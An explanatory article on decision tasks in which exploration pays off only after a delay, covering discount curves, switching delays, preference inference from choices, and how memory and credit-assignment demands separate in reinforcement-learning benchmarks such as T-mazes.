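# Choice tasks in which exploration pays off only after a delay

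## What the task is meant to find out

Exploration means choosing an option partly to learn from it. In these tasks, an agent (a person, an animal or a computer program) can give up something now to learn something, but can act on what it learns only some steps later. The experimenter varies the delay to find out why an agent sticks with what it knows.

Suppose a diner eats out every evening, always at the same restaurant, and walks past a new one that has opened next door. At least four different kinds of diner would behave this way. An onlooker will probably conclude that this one likes the old restaurant better, which may or may not be true.

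One diner has a settled preference. She is a vegetarian, the new place is a steakhouse, and nothing she could learn about its steaks would make it worth a visit. Another would switch if the new place were good, but is so confident that it is bad that checking seems like a wasted evening. A third is impatient. He thinks the new place might well be better and sees that finding out would improve many later dinners, but he cares very little about those dinners compared with tonight's. A fourth ignores future learning. He cares about next month's dinners as much as tonight's and would go if a friend told him the new place was excellent, but he compares the two restaurants as though his opinion of each would never change, so he doesn't consider what he might learn from a visit.

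Preferences and beliefs are harder to separate than these portraits suggest. *Preference Discovery*, an economics paper, assumes that people must learn their preferences from experience. A diner who sincerely reports disliking the new restaurant may therefore be guessing without having tried it. Here, "settled preference" has the stricter meaning that nothing the agent could learn, by tasting or otherwise, would make the uncertain option worth choosing.

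### Exploring, waiting and looking ahead

A diner choosing between a familiar restaurant and a new one has a safe option and an uncertain one. An exploratory action, such as trying the new restaurant, gives up some expected immediate payoff to gain information about an option whose worth is uncertain. If a meal at the familiar restaurant is worth 7 to the diner, and a meal at the new one is worth 6 on average over everything it might turn out to be, one visit to the new restaurant gives up 1. The diner has to weigh this loss against the value of information, which is the expected gain from being able to choose better later. If the new restaurant turns out to be excellent, the diner can eat there for the rest of the year, and if it turns out to be poor, the diner loses only one evening.

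Discounting gives a payoff less weight the further off it is, by multiplying its value by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a meal worth 10 tonight counts as 9 if it comes tomorrow and as 8.1 if it comes the day after. The planning horizon is how far ahead the agent looks, and payoffs beyond it don't count at all. *Agent Design Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the example of a dog, which comes when called to get a reward soon afterwards but plausibly doesn't act for goals months away, whereas people work now for next year's holiday.

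A skiing example from *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, shows how discounting can suppress exploration. The book builds small simulated decision-makers and then works backwards from their behaviour. In the example, simplified here by leaving out a third resort, a skier picks a resort every year for ten years. She knows that Tahoe is worth 1. Chile is worth 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so a first trip there has an expected worth of 0.5, which is 0.5 less than Tahoe. If Chile turns out well, she gains an extra 4 in each of the nine remaining years. A skier who does not discount values this one-in-ten prospect at 3.6, so she tries Chile. A skier with the same beliefs and preferences but a discount factor of one half per year values it at about 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 she would give up on the first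 trip, so she stays away.

A patient agent with a long horizon may still fail to explore. *Modeling Agents* also describes an "Update-myopic" agent, which counts all future rewards but plans as if it would stop learning from observation after a set number of steps. Suppose the agent is looking for dinner in a foreign city and knows of one restaurant of quality 3. Two others are farther away, one of quality 5 and one of quality 0, and the agent can only tell which is which by going there and seeing how busy they are. An agent that expects to learn from this walks over and eats at the better one. The Update-myopic agent, if its cutoff is short enough, assumes it still won't be able to tell them apart when it arrives. Choosing between them at random is worth 2.5 on average, so it settles for the restaurant of quality 3 or investigates somewhere closer.

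The same agent does well on bandit problems, the standard exploration tasks in which an agent picks repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, because it can try any option at any step. Testing it only on a bandit would therefore reveal nothing wrong. Agents that ignore future learning altogether do worse even on these problems. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) studied streams of agents, modelled on customers reading online reviews, who each choose without regard to exploration. They derived stark learning failures for a wide range of such behaviour, including the greedy rule of always choosing the option that currently looks best.

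### How a short-sighted agent comes to look like a contented one

The difference between these diners matters most to someone who wants to infer what a diner likes from what the diner does. Economists call preferences inferred this way revealed preferences. *What are biases anyway*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains that the inference depends on assuming the agent is fully rational. Inverse reinforcement learning, the machine-learning version of this method, usually makes a similar assumption. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) call this assumption a big limitation when the person under observation is still learning how to act well.

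An observer can relax the assumption by treating the agent's beliefs and biases as further unknowns. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this with Bayes' rule:

P(agent | choices) ∝ P(choices | agent) × P(agent)

Here "agent" means a combination of preferences, beliefs, a discount rate and a rate of random error. The credibility of each combination depends on how well it predicts the choices and how plausible it was beforehand. The model uses hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt). This weight falls steeply at first and then flattens, so an agent can plan a sensible meal from a distance but give in to a doughnut when it is close.

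In the most telling case from Evans and colleagues, an agent goes to a doughnut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once, and on the café trip takes a long way round that avoids passing a doughnut shop. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. Under a model without this kind of inconsistency, the agent prefers doughnuts and the café trip can only be noise. Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% (plus or minus 7 points) thought the agent preferred the café. These judgements are compatible with an even split, so they support the model only weakly, but they are evidence against the simple rule that an agent likes best whatever it chooses most often.

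That paper deals with temptation and false belief. *Modeling Agents* has a chapter on failure to explore, with an example close to the diner's case. An agent chooses repeatedly between two options. One always yields chocolate. The other yields either champagne every time or nothing every time, and the agent believes the probability that it yields champagne is 0.3. The observer knows these beliefs and knows that champagne is worth 20 to the agent, but has to infer what chocolate is worth after seeing only that the agent starts by taking the chocolate.

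Suppose the observer assumes the agent is far-sighted. Trying the unknown option once has an expected payoff of 6. With two choices in all, an agent that tries it first can expect 12 plus seven-tenths of the value of a chocolate, while one that stays put gets two chocolates, so refusing to try it makes sense only if a chocolate is worth more than about 9. With ten choices in all, the agent could use a good discovery nine more times, so refusing makes sense only if a chocolate is worth more than about 16. The more choices a far-sighted agent has, the more it must value chocolate to refuse. But an agent that looks only one step ahead refuses whenever a chocolate is worth more than 6, however many choices remain. If such an agent values a chocolate at 7 and refuses with ten choices in all, the observer would wrongly infer a value of at least 16.

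When the observer in the textbook's example could also consider agents with short look-aheads, the inferred liking for chocolate no longer had to climb with the number of choices, because short-sightedness could explain the refusal instead. This doesn't amount to detecting short-sightedness, because both explanations fit the one choice observed, and the probability assigned to each depends heavily on its prior probability. The example also uses a hard cutoff on look-ahead, and the textbook leaves the version with a discounting agent as an exercise.

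The error also makes predictions worse. In a companion example, an agent has ten days to do an unpleasant job and keeps putting it off. With two days left, an observer who assumes consistent planning is almost certain that the agent does not care about the reward, and puts the probability that it will do the job at the last minute at 0.005. An observer who allows for discounting puts it at about 0.2. When the agent does the job, the first observer has to conclude that the agent cared a great deal about the reward and had been acting almost at random.

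*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) argues that any fixed assumption about bias, such as that everyone is somewhat short-sighted, will be wrong for real people, and proposes learning the bias from data. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas likewise infer an agent's goals together with how much computation it spends on planning. These methods need situations in which the candidate explanations predict different behaviour. But all four diners go to the old restaurant with near certainty every evening, so the term P(choices | agent) in Bayes' rule is the same for each of them. A hundred further evenings would leave the observer as undecided as before unless someone changes the diner's situation.

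### Moving the usefulness of the information

To separate impatience from a settled preference, the experimenter changes when the information becomes useful. Suppose the diner leaves tomorrow on a trip of *d* days, during which she eats whatever the hotel serves, then comes home to thirty evenings of free choice. She takes the trip whichever restaurant she picks tonight. She gives up as much as before by trying the new restaurant, and what she learns can improve the same thirty dinners, so only the wait differs. The experimenter starts with *d* = 0, where the free evenings begin tomorrow, then lengthens the trip step by step and watches whether she explores and, if so, at what trip length she stops.

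A diner with a settled preference refuses to try the new place at *d* = 0 and at every longer delay, because she has no use for information about it. An impatient diner may well try it when the thirty evenings start tomorrow, but not when they start in a month. The longest delay at which she still explores is her switching delay. A more patient diner with the same tastes and beliefs would have a longer switching delay.

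Refusal at every delay does not by itself prove a settled preference. A diner who is confident that the new place is bad may refuse throughout because she thinks a good meal there is too unlikely to be worth an evening, even if she could use the discovery at once. A diner who ignores future learning also refuses throughout, because he gives the information no value whenever it arrives. So does a diner too impatient to care even about tomorrow, like the agent that looked one step ahead and took the chocolate. If a reliable friend told them that the new place was superb, all three would change their choice, but the vegetarian would not. This is one reason a delay task needs conditions that vary something other than the delay.

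Exploration that occurs at short delays and stops at longer ones is the more informative result. If a diner tries the new place at *d* = 0 when she would not have gone for the meal alone, she values what she would learn, which rules out both a settled preference and a complete disregard for future learning. The delay at which she stops exploring is harder to interpret. It depends on the discount factor γ, but also on what she gives up by visiting, how much better the new place might be and how likely she thinks that is, so a researcher can't infer γ without knowing the other three. She may also stop for reasons other than caring little about the future. The economists Gabaix and Laibson argue that people who forecast distant payoffs poorly act as if they discounted them, and do so less when they have more experience or spend more time thinking. If so, a diner might stop exploring at a delay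 of ten days at first and at twenty after some practice with the task, with no change in how much she cares about the dinners at the end of the trip.

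## How delay changes the value of exploring

The task's stakes and the agent's beliefs and discount factor determine the agent's switching delay. With two options and a single try, calculating it takes only a few lines.

### The case without a delay

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, treat exploring as an investment. Their agent has a safe option that gives a reward of F on every step, with F between 0 and 1. The uncertain option gives a reward on every step of 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. The agent thinks it is good with probability ψ, which is less than F, and one try reveals which it is.

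Trying the uncertain option gives up F − ψ, the safe option's reward minus the uncertain option's average reward. The agent then stays with the uncertain option if it is good, gaining 1 − F on every later step, and otherwise returns to the safe option with no further loss. Before the try, the expected gain per later step is therefore D = ψ(1 − F), which Tannira and Bettencourt call a dividend.

The first dividend comes one step after the try and has weight γ, the next has weight γ², and so on. These weights add up to γ/(1 − γ), so exploring pays when

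Dγ/(1 − γ) > F − ψ

Suppose the safe option gives a reward of 0.5 and the agent believes the uncertain option has a 0.3 chance of being good. Trying the uncertain option once lowers the expected immediate reward by 0.2 but adds an expected 0.15 to each later step. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 values those later gains at 1.35, and one with γ = 0.7 values them at 0.35, so both explore. An agent with γ = 0.5 values them at only 0.15 and does not explore. Exploring is worthwhile only when γ is above about 0.57.

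Giving up 0.2 now to gain 0.15 per step afterward is a return of 75% per step. An agent with γ = 0.9 requires a return of only about 11% to give up a reward now, whereas one with γ = 0.5 requires 100%. The second agent is therefore right, given its discount factor, to turn down even this high return.

The same condition also gives the safe payoff at which the agent is indifferent between exploring and taking the safe option. This is the uncertain option's Gittins index, a standard tool for bandit problems, and in this model it equals ψ/(1 − γ + γψ). With ψ = 0.3, the index is 0.81 for γ = 0.9, 0.59 for γ = 0.7 and 0.46 for γ = 0.5. All three exceed 0.3, so even the agent with γ = 0.5 would give up some immediate payoff to explore, though less than 0.2.

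### Adding the delay

Tannira and Bettencourt let the agent use what it learns on the very next step. The extension to a delay is not in their paper, but it needs only one change. If d extra steps separate the try from the first choice that the information can improve, the first dividend arrives d + 1 steps after the try, and exploring pays when

Dγ^(d+1)/(1 − γ) > F − ψ

Each extra step multiplies the gain by γ and leaves the cost alone. Solving for d gives

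d < ln[(F − ψ)(1 − γ)/D] / ln γ − 1

The switching delay is the largest whole number that satisfies this inequality. If the right-hand side is zero or negative, the agent doesn't explore even at d = 0.

In the example, the agent with γ = 0.9 values the information at 0.203 when d = 18, just above the cost of 0.2, and at 0.182 when d = 19, so its switching delay is 18. The agent with γ = 0.7 explores at d = 1, where it values the information at 0.245, but not at d = 2, where the value falls to 0.172. The agent with γ = 0.5 refuses at every delay, just as an agent with no interest in the uncertain option would, but it could explore if the cost were lower.

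Real tasks end. If the agent can use the information only N times, the gain becomes

Dγ^(d+1)(1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ)

and the rest of the calculation goes through as before, provided that N stays the same at every delay. The table gives switching delays for the example with unlimited later uses and with ten.

| Discount factor γ | Switching delay, unlimited uses | Switching delay, ten uses |
|---|---|---|
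| 0.5 | never explores | never explores |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 14 |
| 0.95 | 51 | 33 |
| 0.99 | 428 | 195 |

An agent that doesn't discount (γ = 1) has no switching delay. The information is worth N × D however late it comes, so in the example two later uses are enough to make the agent explore at any delay.

The table shows that a switching delay gives only a coarse estimate of γ for impatient agents. With unlimited uses, a switching delay of 1 fits any γ between about 0.67 and 0.72. The estimate is very precise for patient agents, since a switching delay of 18 fits only values between about 0.900 and 0.903, but as γ rises further, the delays needed soon reach hundreds of steps.

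That precision also depends on knowing what the agent believes. If the agent with γ = 0.9 gives the uncertain option a 0.2 chance of being good instead of 0.3, the expected loss from trying it is 0.3, the dividend drops to 0.1, and the agent's switching delay falls from 18 to 10. An agent with γ = 0.86 and the original belief also has a switching delay of 10. An experimenter who misjudges the agent's belief by 0.1 would therefore report a difference in patience that does not exist.

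The calculation is closely related to the effective horizon in reinforcement-learning theory. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines this as a stretch of time long enough to contain all but a small share ε of the total weight an agent gives to the present and future. For an exponential discounter, the share left after one step for the try and d steps of waiting is γ^(d+1). In the example with unlimited uses, the agent with γ = 0.9 explores as long as that share is more than about 13%. Its switching delay is essentially a measure of its effective horizon, for an ε set by the stakes of the task.

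### What the calculation assumes

The formula holds if the agent can neither see the result of trying the uncertain option nor choose that option again until the delay is over. If it could see a good result and return to the option immediately, it would start benefiting on the next step, regardless of the intended delay. The payoffs during the wait must also be the same whether or not the agent tried the uncertain option, so that they cancel out of the comparison.

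The cost of F − ψ assumes that the payoff of the try itself, worth ψ on average, counts from the moment of the try, even though the agent can't see the result yet. If the agent receives this payoff only after the delay, the agent discounts it too, and the cost of exploring rises with the delay. With γ = 0.9 and unlimited uses, the switching delay would then be 11 instead of 18.

The agent also gets only one chance to explore. This is easy to overlook, and the travelling diner of the previous section shows why it matters. She can try the new restaurant tonight, before her trip, but nothing stops her from trying it on her first evening home instead. If she waits, she pays the cost later, when it weighs less, and loses only one evening's use of the information. Comparing the two plans shows that she should go tonight only if

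γ^(d+1) > (F − ψ)/(F − ψ + D)

With the example's numbers and γ = 0.9, the switching delay drops from 18 to 4. When d is 5 or more, she declines to go tonight because she plans to go later, and an observer who applied the original formula would think she is much less patient than she is. The formula is right for her only if tonight is her only chance to try the restaurant, for instance because it will afterwards admit only people who have already eaten there.

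In ordinary bandit problems, being able to explore later gives the agent no reason to put off exploring. Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, studied an agent choosing between one known and one unknown option. They showed that, for a class of discount sequences they call regular, once it is optimal to pick the known option, it remains optimal to keep picking it. This class includes exponential discounting and a fixed number of equally weighted choices. An optimal agent therefore explores at the start or not at all.

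Eick (1985), in *Two-armed Bandits with Delayed Responses*, studied a clinical trial with a known treatment and an unknown one, where the doctor has to treat the next patient before learning how long the last one will live. If no results are pending, and the doctor either discounts exponentially or gives equal weight to a known number of patients, the unknown treatment should still come first if it is used at all. Once some patients are on the unknown treatment, the doctor may do best to give the known one for a while as results from the earlier patients come in, and then return to the unknown one. But in Eick's model every use of the unknown treatment has the same kind of lag, whereas the diner's second chance is worth waiting for because it comes after the trip is over and so has no lag.

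### Other ways of discounting

So far the agent has discounted exponentially, by the same factor γ at every step. The condition for exploring is easy to generalise. If w(t) is the weight the agent gives to a payoff t steps away, and w(0) = 1, it explores when

D × [w(d+1) + w(d+2) + … + w(d+N)] > F − ψ

In the example, the weights of the later uses must add up to more than 4/3.

Hyperbolic discounting, whose weights 1/(1 + kt) fall steeply and then flatten, is a poor model for this task if the later uses are unlimited. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *Time Consistent Discounting* that hyperbolic weights have no finite sum. A hyperbolic discounter would therefore put an infinite value on a benefit that never stopped, and would explore at any finite delay, however much it lost by doing so. Comparing discount curves therefore requires a fixed number of later uses.

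Quasi-hyperbolic discounting gives full weight to an immediate payoff and weight βδ^t to a payoff t steps away, where δ is an ordinary discount factor and β, between 0 and 1, reduces all delayed payoffs by the same factor. A low β is one way to describe present bias, the tendency to overweight what happens now. Rich and Gureckis (2019), in *Does a bias toward the present influence exploratory choice?*, use this curve because the hyperbolic curve, though it often fits data well, is hard to work with. They concede that the quasi-hyperbolic curve leaves unclear when the present ends, so a reward 30 seconds away might or might not count as immediate.

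An agent with a fixed planning horizon discounts nothing that falls within it.

The table shows the value of the information to each kind of agent at different delays, with ten later uses and a dividend of 0.15. The exponential agent has γ = 0.9, the hyperbolic agent has k = 0.2, and the quasi-hyperbolic agent has δ = 0.9 and β = 0.5. The fixed-horizon agent counts the current step and the next 16. The last two columns give the switching delay when the try costs 0.2, as before, and when a fee doubles the cost to 0.4 without changing the dividend.

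| Discounting | d = 0 | d = 5 | d = 10 | d = 15 | d = 20 | d = 30 | Switching delay, cost 0.2 | Switching delay, cost 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 14 | 7 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 27 | 8 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 7 | 0 |
| Fixed horizon | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 13 |

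With no delay, the hyperbolic agent values the information less than the exponential agent does, but it keeps exploring at delays almost twice as long. Its discount curve flattens as the delay grows, so each further step of waiting reduces the information's value only slightly. The agent with a fixed horizon, by contrast, loses nothing over the first six steps of delay, because all ten uses still fall within its horizon. After that it loses one use per step and soon has no reason to explore.

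At a cost of 0.2, the exponential agent and the fixed-horizon agent have the same switching delay, 14. A single switching delay therefore can't identify an agent's curve, but repeating the test at a higher cost can help. Doubling the cost shortens the exponential agent's switching delay by 7 steps and the fixed-horizon agent's by 1. It shortens the hyperbolic agent's by 19 steps, because a small change in the required gain corresponds to a large change in delay where that agent's curve is flat.

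An experimenter can't distinguish exponential from quasi-hyperbolic agents by varying the delay, however finely. In this task the information can only be used in the future, even at d = 0, so β reduces the whole gain by the same proportion at every delay. A quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 0.5 therefore makes exactly the same choices as an exponential agent with the same δ who loses twice as much by trying. The experimenter can't tell from the choices whether the agent is present-biased or minds the loss from trying more than the experimenter assumed.

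An agent can have any of these discount curves without caring less about the future. Lattimore and Hutter mention that one can justify exponential discounting by supposing that the agent has a probability of 1 − γ of dying at each step. An agent that cares about every step equally but expects a 10% chance per step that the task will end has the same switching delay as an agent with γ = 0.9. Tannira and Bettencourt derive the hyperbolic curve in a similar way. If an agent doesn't know the risk per step and averages over the possibilities, its discount rate declines with delay. For one particular distribution of possible risks, this gives exactly the hyperbolic formula.

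### Postponing the cost together with the benefit

A delay can come between the try and its usefulness, as it has so far, or before both. In the second case, the agent decides now whether to make the try s steps from now, so the loss and the gain both move further away by the same amount. The two kinds of delay have different effects, and for some agents opposite ones.

In an example from Rich and Gureckis, an agent chooses five times between two actions. One always gives a reward of 2. The other picks from a large set of uncertain options, each of which has a 25% chance of being one that always gives 4 and otherwise always gives nothing. Exploring on the first choice gives 1 on average, which is 1 less than the safe action. It also gives the agent a 25% chance of finding an option that gives 2 more than the safe action on each of the four remaining choices, an expected gain of 0.5 per choice.

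For an exponential discounter with δ = 0.9, the four gains are worth 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656), or about 1.55. That is more than the cost of 1, so the agent explores. A present-biased agent with the same δ and β = 0.5 halves the gains to about 0.77 but feels the cost in full, so it refuses. Rich and Gureckis also let the agent try again after a failure, which lowers the totals slightly but does not change either decision. (Anyone who repeats the calculation should read 0.9 as a factor per step. The formula Rich and Gureckis print, r·e^(−δt), would with δ = 0.9 discount so steeply that even the unbiased agent refused.)

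If the present-biased agent commits five steps in advance, the cost of exploring no longer falls in the present, so β halves it along with the gains. Discounting over the five steps also multiplies both by 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The net value of exploring is then about 0.5 × 0.59 × 0.55, or 0.16, which is positive, so the agent commits to exploring. In the model, committing even one step ahead would have been enough. Rich and Gureckis therefore predicted that people would explore more if the outcomes of all their choices were delayed, but their experiments did not find this effect.

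Delaying only the gains doesn't change this agent's choice, because it already refuses to explore when the information is useful at once, and any delay makes the gains smaller still. The unbiased agent still explores when up to four steps separate the try from the four later choices. Having it decide before the whole episode begins doesn't change its choice, because exponential discounting scales the loss from exploring and the later gains by the same factor.

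Under other discount curves, the effect of notice depends on the weight of the gains relative to the weight of the loss from trying, which is w(s + j)/w(s) for a gain j steps after the try. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) notes that the corresponding ratio between successive steps is constant under exponential discounting but generally depends on time under other curves. For a hyperbolic agent, the ratio rises towards 1 as the try moves further into the future. The hyperbolic agent in the table refuses to try when d = 28, but it would agree to the same try, with the same wait afterwards, if everything started one step later. With a fixed horizon, notice has the opposite effect because the gains fall beyond the horizon before the loss does, so an agent that would explore today may decline to commit to exploring in fifteen steps' time.

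People show the same pattern with money. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. They also prove that if a discount curve depends only on how far away a payoff is, it must be exponential for an agent never to change its plans merely because time has passed.

This matters when a task offers repeated chances to explore. At the first choice in Rich and Gureckis's example, the present-biased agent declines to explore, but it values exploring at the second choice at about +0.10, so it plans to explore then. When the second choice arrives, the downside is immediate and only three later choices remain, so the agent now values exploring at about −0.39 and declines again. Too few choices are left for it to want to explore at the third either, so it never does. It makes five safe choices, just as an agent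 with a settled preference would, even though it initially planned to explore.

Several models produce this kind of procrastination. In *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014), which uses the quasi-hyperbolic curve, someone who has to send a package keeps putting off the one-time effort until the end of the period. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent with a two-step horizon that can collect a reward at any time, but the reward grows a little with each step it waits. At every step the agent plans to collect on the next one, so it ends up with nothing. In *A Theory of Self-Prospection* (Borisova and Vellodi, 2024), a present-biased decision-maker faces a two-option problem with one risky option and is indecisive whatever form of feedback it gets, because it wants to procrastinate.

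A hyperbolic discount curve does not always lead to procrastination. In the simulations of *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), a hyperbolic agent postponed a delayed reward forever when its discounting parameter was 1.8, but kept to its plans at every other setting measured. Artificial agents can be designed to discount this way. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) describes a learning agent that acts on approximately hyperbolic weights. An experimenter who does not know an agent's curve can prevent procrastination from affecting the results by making the offer only once. Also asking the agent to commit in advance would show whether it refused the offer because the loss was immediate.

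## Where in the task to put the delay

A gardener who wants to plant a pear tree pays a laboratory to test her soil. The results take three weeks to arrive, and by then the ground has frozen, so she can't plant until spring. After planting, she waits years for fruit. All three waits delay the benefit of the test, but they are difficult in different ways. While the laboratory works, she only has to wait. Over the winter, she also has to remember the results. The years of growth are hardest for someone who has to learn from experience whether soil tests are worth buying, because they must connect a good crop with a test they paid for years earlier.

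An exploration task can contain the same three gaps. The result gap runs from the exploratory action to the observation it produces, the use gap from that observation to the first choice it can improve, and the payoff gap from that choice to its payoff. The delay *d* in the earlier formulas is the result gap plus the use gap, and doesn't include the payoff gap.

For an agent that knows the rules and never forgets, only the total delay matters, and the earlier condition for exploring applies with *d* replaced by the sum of the three gaps. In the running example with unlimited later uses, an agent with γ = 0.9 explores if the gaps total 18 steps or fewer. This assumes that only the later payoffs are delayed. If the payoff of the try were delayed as well, the agent would give up more by exploring and would stop at a shorter delay. An agent that forgets, or that has to learn the payoffs by trial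 and error, may behave very differently depending on where those 18 steps go.

### Memory length and credit assignment length

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines two lengths that measure these demands. Both concern an agent that receives an observation, acts and receives a reward at each of T steps. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Its memory length is the smallest n for which each choice depends only on the last n observations and the actions taken between them. A policy that needs only the current observation has a memory length of 1.

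The memory length of the best policy can be hard to determine, so Ni and colleagues proved an upper bound that is easier to work out from the task's rules. The bound is the smallest number of recent observations that can predict both the current reward and the next observation as accurately as the full history can. It can be far higher than the memory length the best policy needs. In a card task called Repeat First, the agent earns rewards by repeating the first card it saw, for up to 831 steps. The reward depends on that first card throughout, but the agent can copy its previous action, so a memory length of 2 is enough.

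Credit assignment length measures how long it takes for the best action to prove better than the alternatives. Let G_n(h, a) be the expected total reward over the next n steps if the agent has seen history h, takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. Let a* be a greedy action, meaning one with the highest expected total over the whole remainder of the task. The credit assignment length at h is then

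c(h) = the smallest n for which G_n(h, a*) > G_n(h, a′) for every non-greedy action a′

A policy's credit assignment length is the largest c(h) among the histories it can reach, and a task's credit assignment length is the smallest such length among its optimal policies. If the only reward comes at the end, the task's length is T. The simplest form of temporal-difference learning, a common learning method, passes information about a reward back one step per update. The credit assignment length is the number of these updates, working backwards from the reward, that the agent needs before it can tell that the early action was the right one.

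### One environment for each gap

The running example can be turned into three small environments, each with one long gap. In each, the agent chooses the uncertain or the safe option at step 1, and later makes ten more choices between the two. There is no discounting.

A designer can lengthen the result gap by leaving the screen blank for k steps after the try, with nothing for the agent to decide. The result then appears and stays on the screen during the ten choices, each of which brings its reward immediately. To lengthen the use gap, the designer can show the result right after the try, remove it, and make the agent wait k steps before the ten choices begin. To lengthen the payoff gap, the designer can show the result right after the try, leave it on the screen, and start the ten choices immediately, but deliver the reward for each choice k steps late.

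| Gap of k extra steps | What the agent must do | Memory length | Credit assignment length at the try | Credit assignment length at the first later choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result gap | Wait | 1 | k + 3 | 1 |
| Use gap | Remember the result | k + 1 | k + 3 | 1 |
| Payoff gap | Link a late reward to an early act | 1 | k + 3 | k + 1 |

Exploring loses 0.2 on the try and gains 0.15 on each later use, so its total reward is higher only after the second later use. That takes k + 3 steps, including the try. The agent needs a memory length of k + 1 because its first later choice depends on a result it saw k steps earlier. After that, it can repeat its own last choice, as in Repeat First.

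The credit assignment length at the try is the same in every row. Wherever the experimenter puts the delay, an agent that has to discover by trial and error that exploring is worthwhile must connect the try to a payoff that comes after the whole delay. The last column does vary between rows. With a long payoff gap, the agent may never even learn to take an option that the screen shows to be good. If it then stops exploring, the experimenter can't tell whether it cared too little about the later payoffs or had never learned to use the information.

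The environment for the result gap keeps its memory length of 1 only because the agent makes no decisions while it waits. Ni and colleagues assign a memory length of n to tasks in which every observation arrives n steps late. An agent that keeps acting in such a task has to remember what it has done since the last observation it received.

### Ready-made tasks that lengthen one thing

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduces a set of small diagnostic tasks, most of which vary a single difficulty. Two of them match gaps in the table but have no exploratory action.

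In "memory length", the agent sees a cue of −1 or +1 at the first step and must give the matching answer at step N, with N between 1 and 100. Nothing it does before step N matters, and the reward comes immediately after the answer. The task therefore has a long use gap, a memory length of N and a credit assignment length of 1, although the paper's appendix lists it under credit assignment. Osband and colleagues found that two agents without memory learned nothing beyond N = 1. An agent with a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from step to step, did well up to N = 30 and then dropped sharply to chance. They had trained this network by passing errors back through at most 30 steps. In an exploration task, the same limit could produce an agent that explores when the delay is up to about 30 steps but not when it is longer, which an observer could easily mistake for a switching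 delay.

"Umbrella length" has a long payoff gap. Only the first decision matters, its consequence comes up to 100 steps later, and random rewards unrelated to the decision arrive in between. The agent can always see what it decided, so it needs no memory. DQN, a standard learning agent without memory, did quite well on the group of tasks that includes this one and extremely poorly on the memory tasks, so in practice an agent can learn from delayed consequences even if it can't remember earlier information.

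"Deep sea" mainly tests whether an agent can find a reward, although the reward is also delayed. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and an agent that moves right every time receives a reward of 1 at the end. The credit assignment length is N, but finding the reward is harder, because an agent that moves at random succeeds with probability 2^−N. That is about one in a thousand for N = 10 and one in a quadrillion for N = 50. Of the three agents that Osband and colleagues compared, only the one built for efficient exploration coped with large grids. Discounting can't easily explain why the others failed. Even with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and N = 50, the final reward is worth about 0.0057 at the start and the discounted penalties total about 0.0020, so an agent that knew where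 the reward was would still go right.

The fourth relevant task, "discounting chain", is the closest in purpose to a measure of patience. The paper describes it only as an experiment on the discounting horizon and leaves the reward schedule to the published code. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* fully specifies a task with the same purpose. At every step the agent can take a small reward immediately or continue, and after N steps of continuing it receives a reward more than N times as large. Nothing is hidden from the agent, so an agent that plans from a map of the task needs neither memory nor curiosity. An experimenter can use such a task alongside a delay task to estimate the agent's discounting separately. However, the agent can quit at any step, so one whose plans change over time may start toward the large reward and give up partway.

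### The T-shaped mazes

Ni and colleagues surveyed about thirty existing tasks and found that many meant to test memory also required long credit assignment, and that many meant to test credit assignment also required long memory. They built two mazes to separate the two requirements. Each is a long corridor that ends in a junction, with one possible goal up and one down.

In the passive maze, the agent starts on the square where it can see which goal is correct. It walks T − 1 steps to the junction and turns at step T. A correct turn earns 1, and the agent loses 1/(T − 1) for each step on which it is behind schedule. A perfect agent scores 1. An agent without memory does best by walking straight to the junction and guessing, which averages 0.5. The memory length is T, because the last action depends on the first observation. The credit assignment length is 1, because falling behind or turning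 the wrong way lowers the reward immediately. This depends on the penalty for falling behind. Bakker's 2001 T-maze is almost identical but doesn't penalise an agent for walking the wrong way, and Ni and colleagues put its credit assignment length close to T.

In the active maze, the agent starts one step to the right of the square with the cue. The best plan is to step left, read the cue and then walk to the junction. An agent that skips the cue loses nothing until the final turn, when it has to guess, so the credit assignment length at the first step is T. The memory length is also T. The agent sees the cue as soon as it steps left and receives the reward as soon as it turns, so the whole delay is in the use gap.

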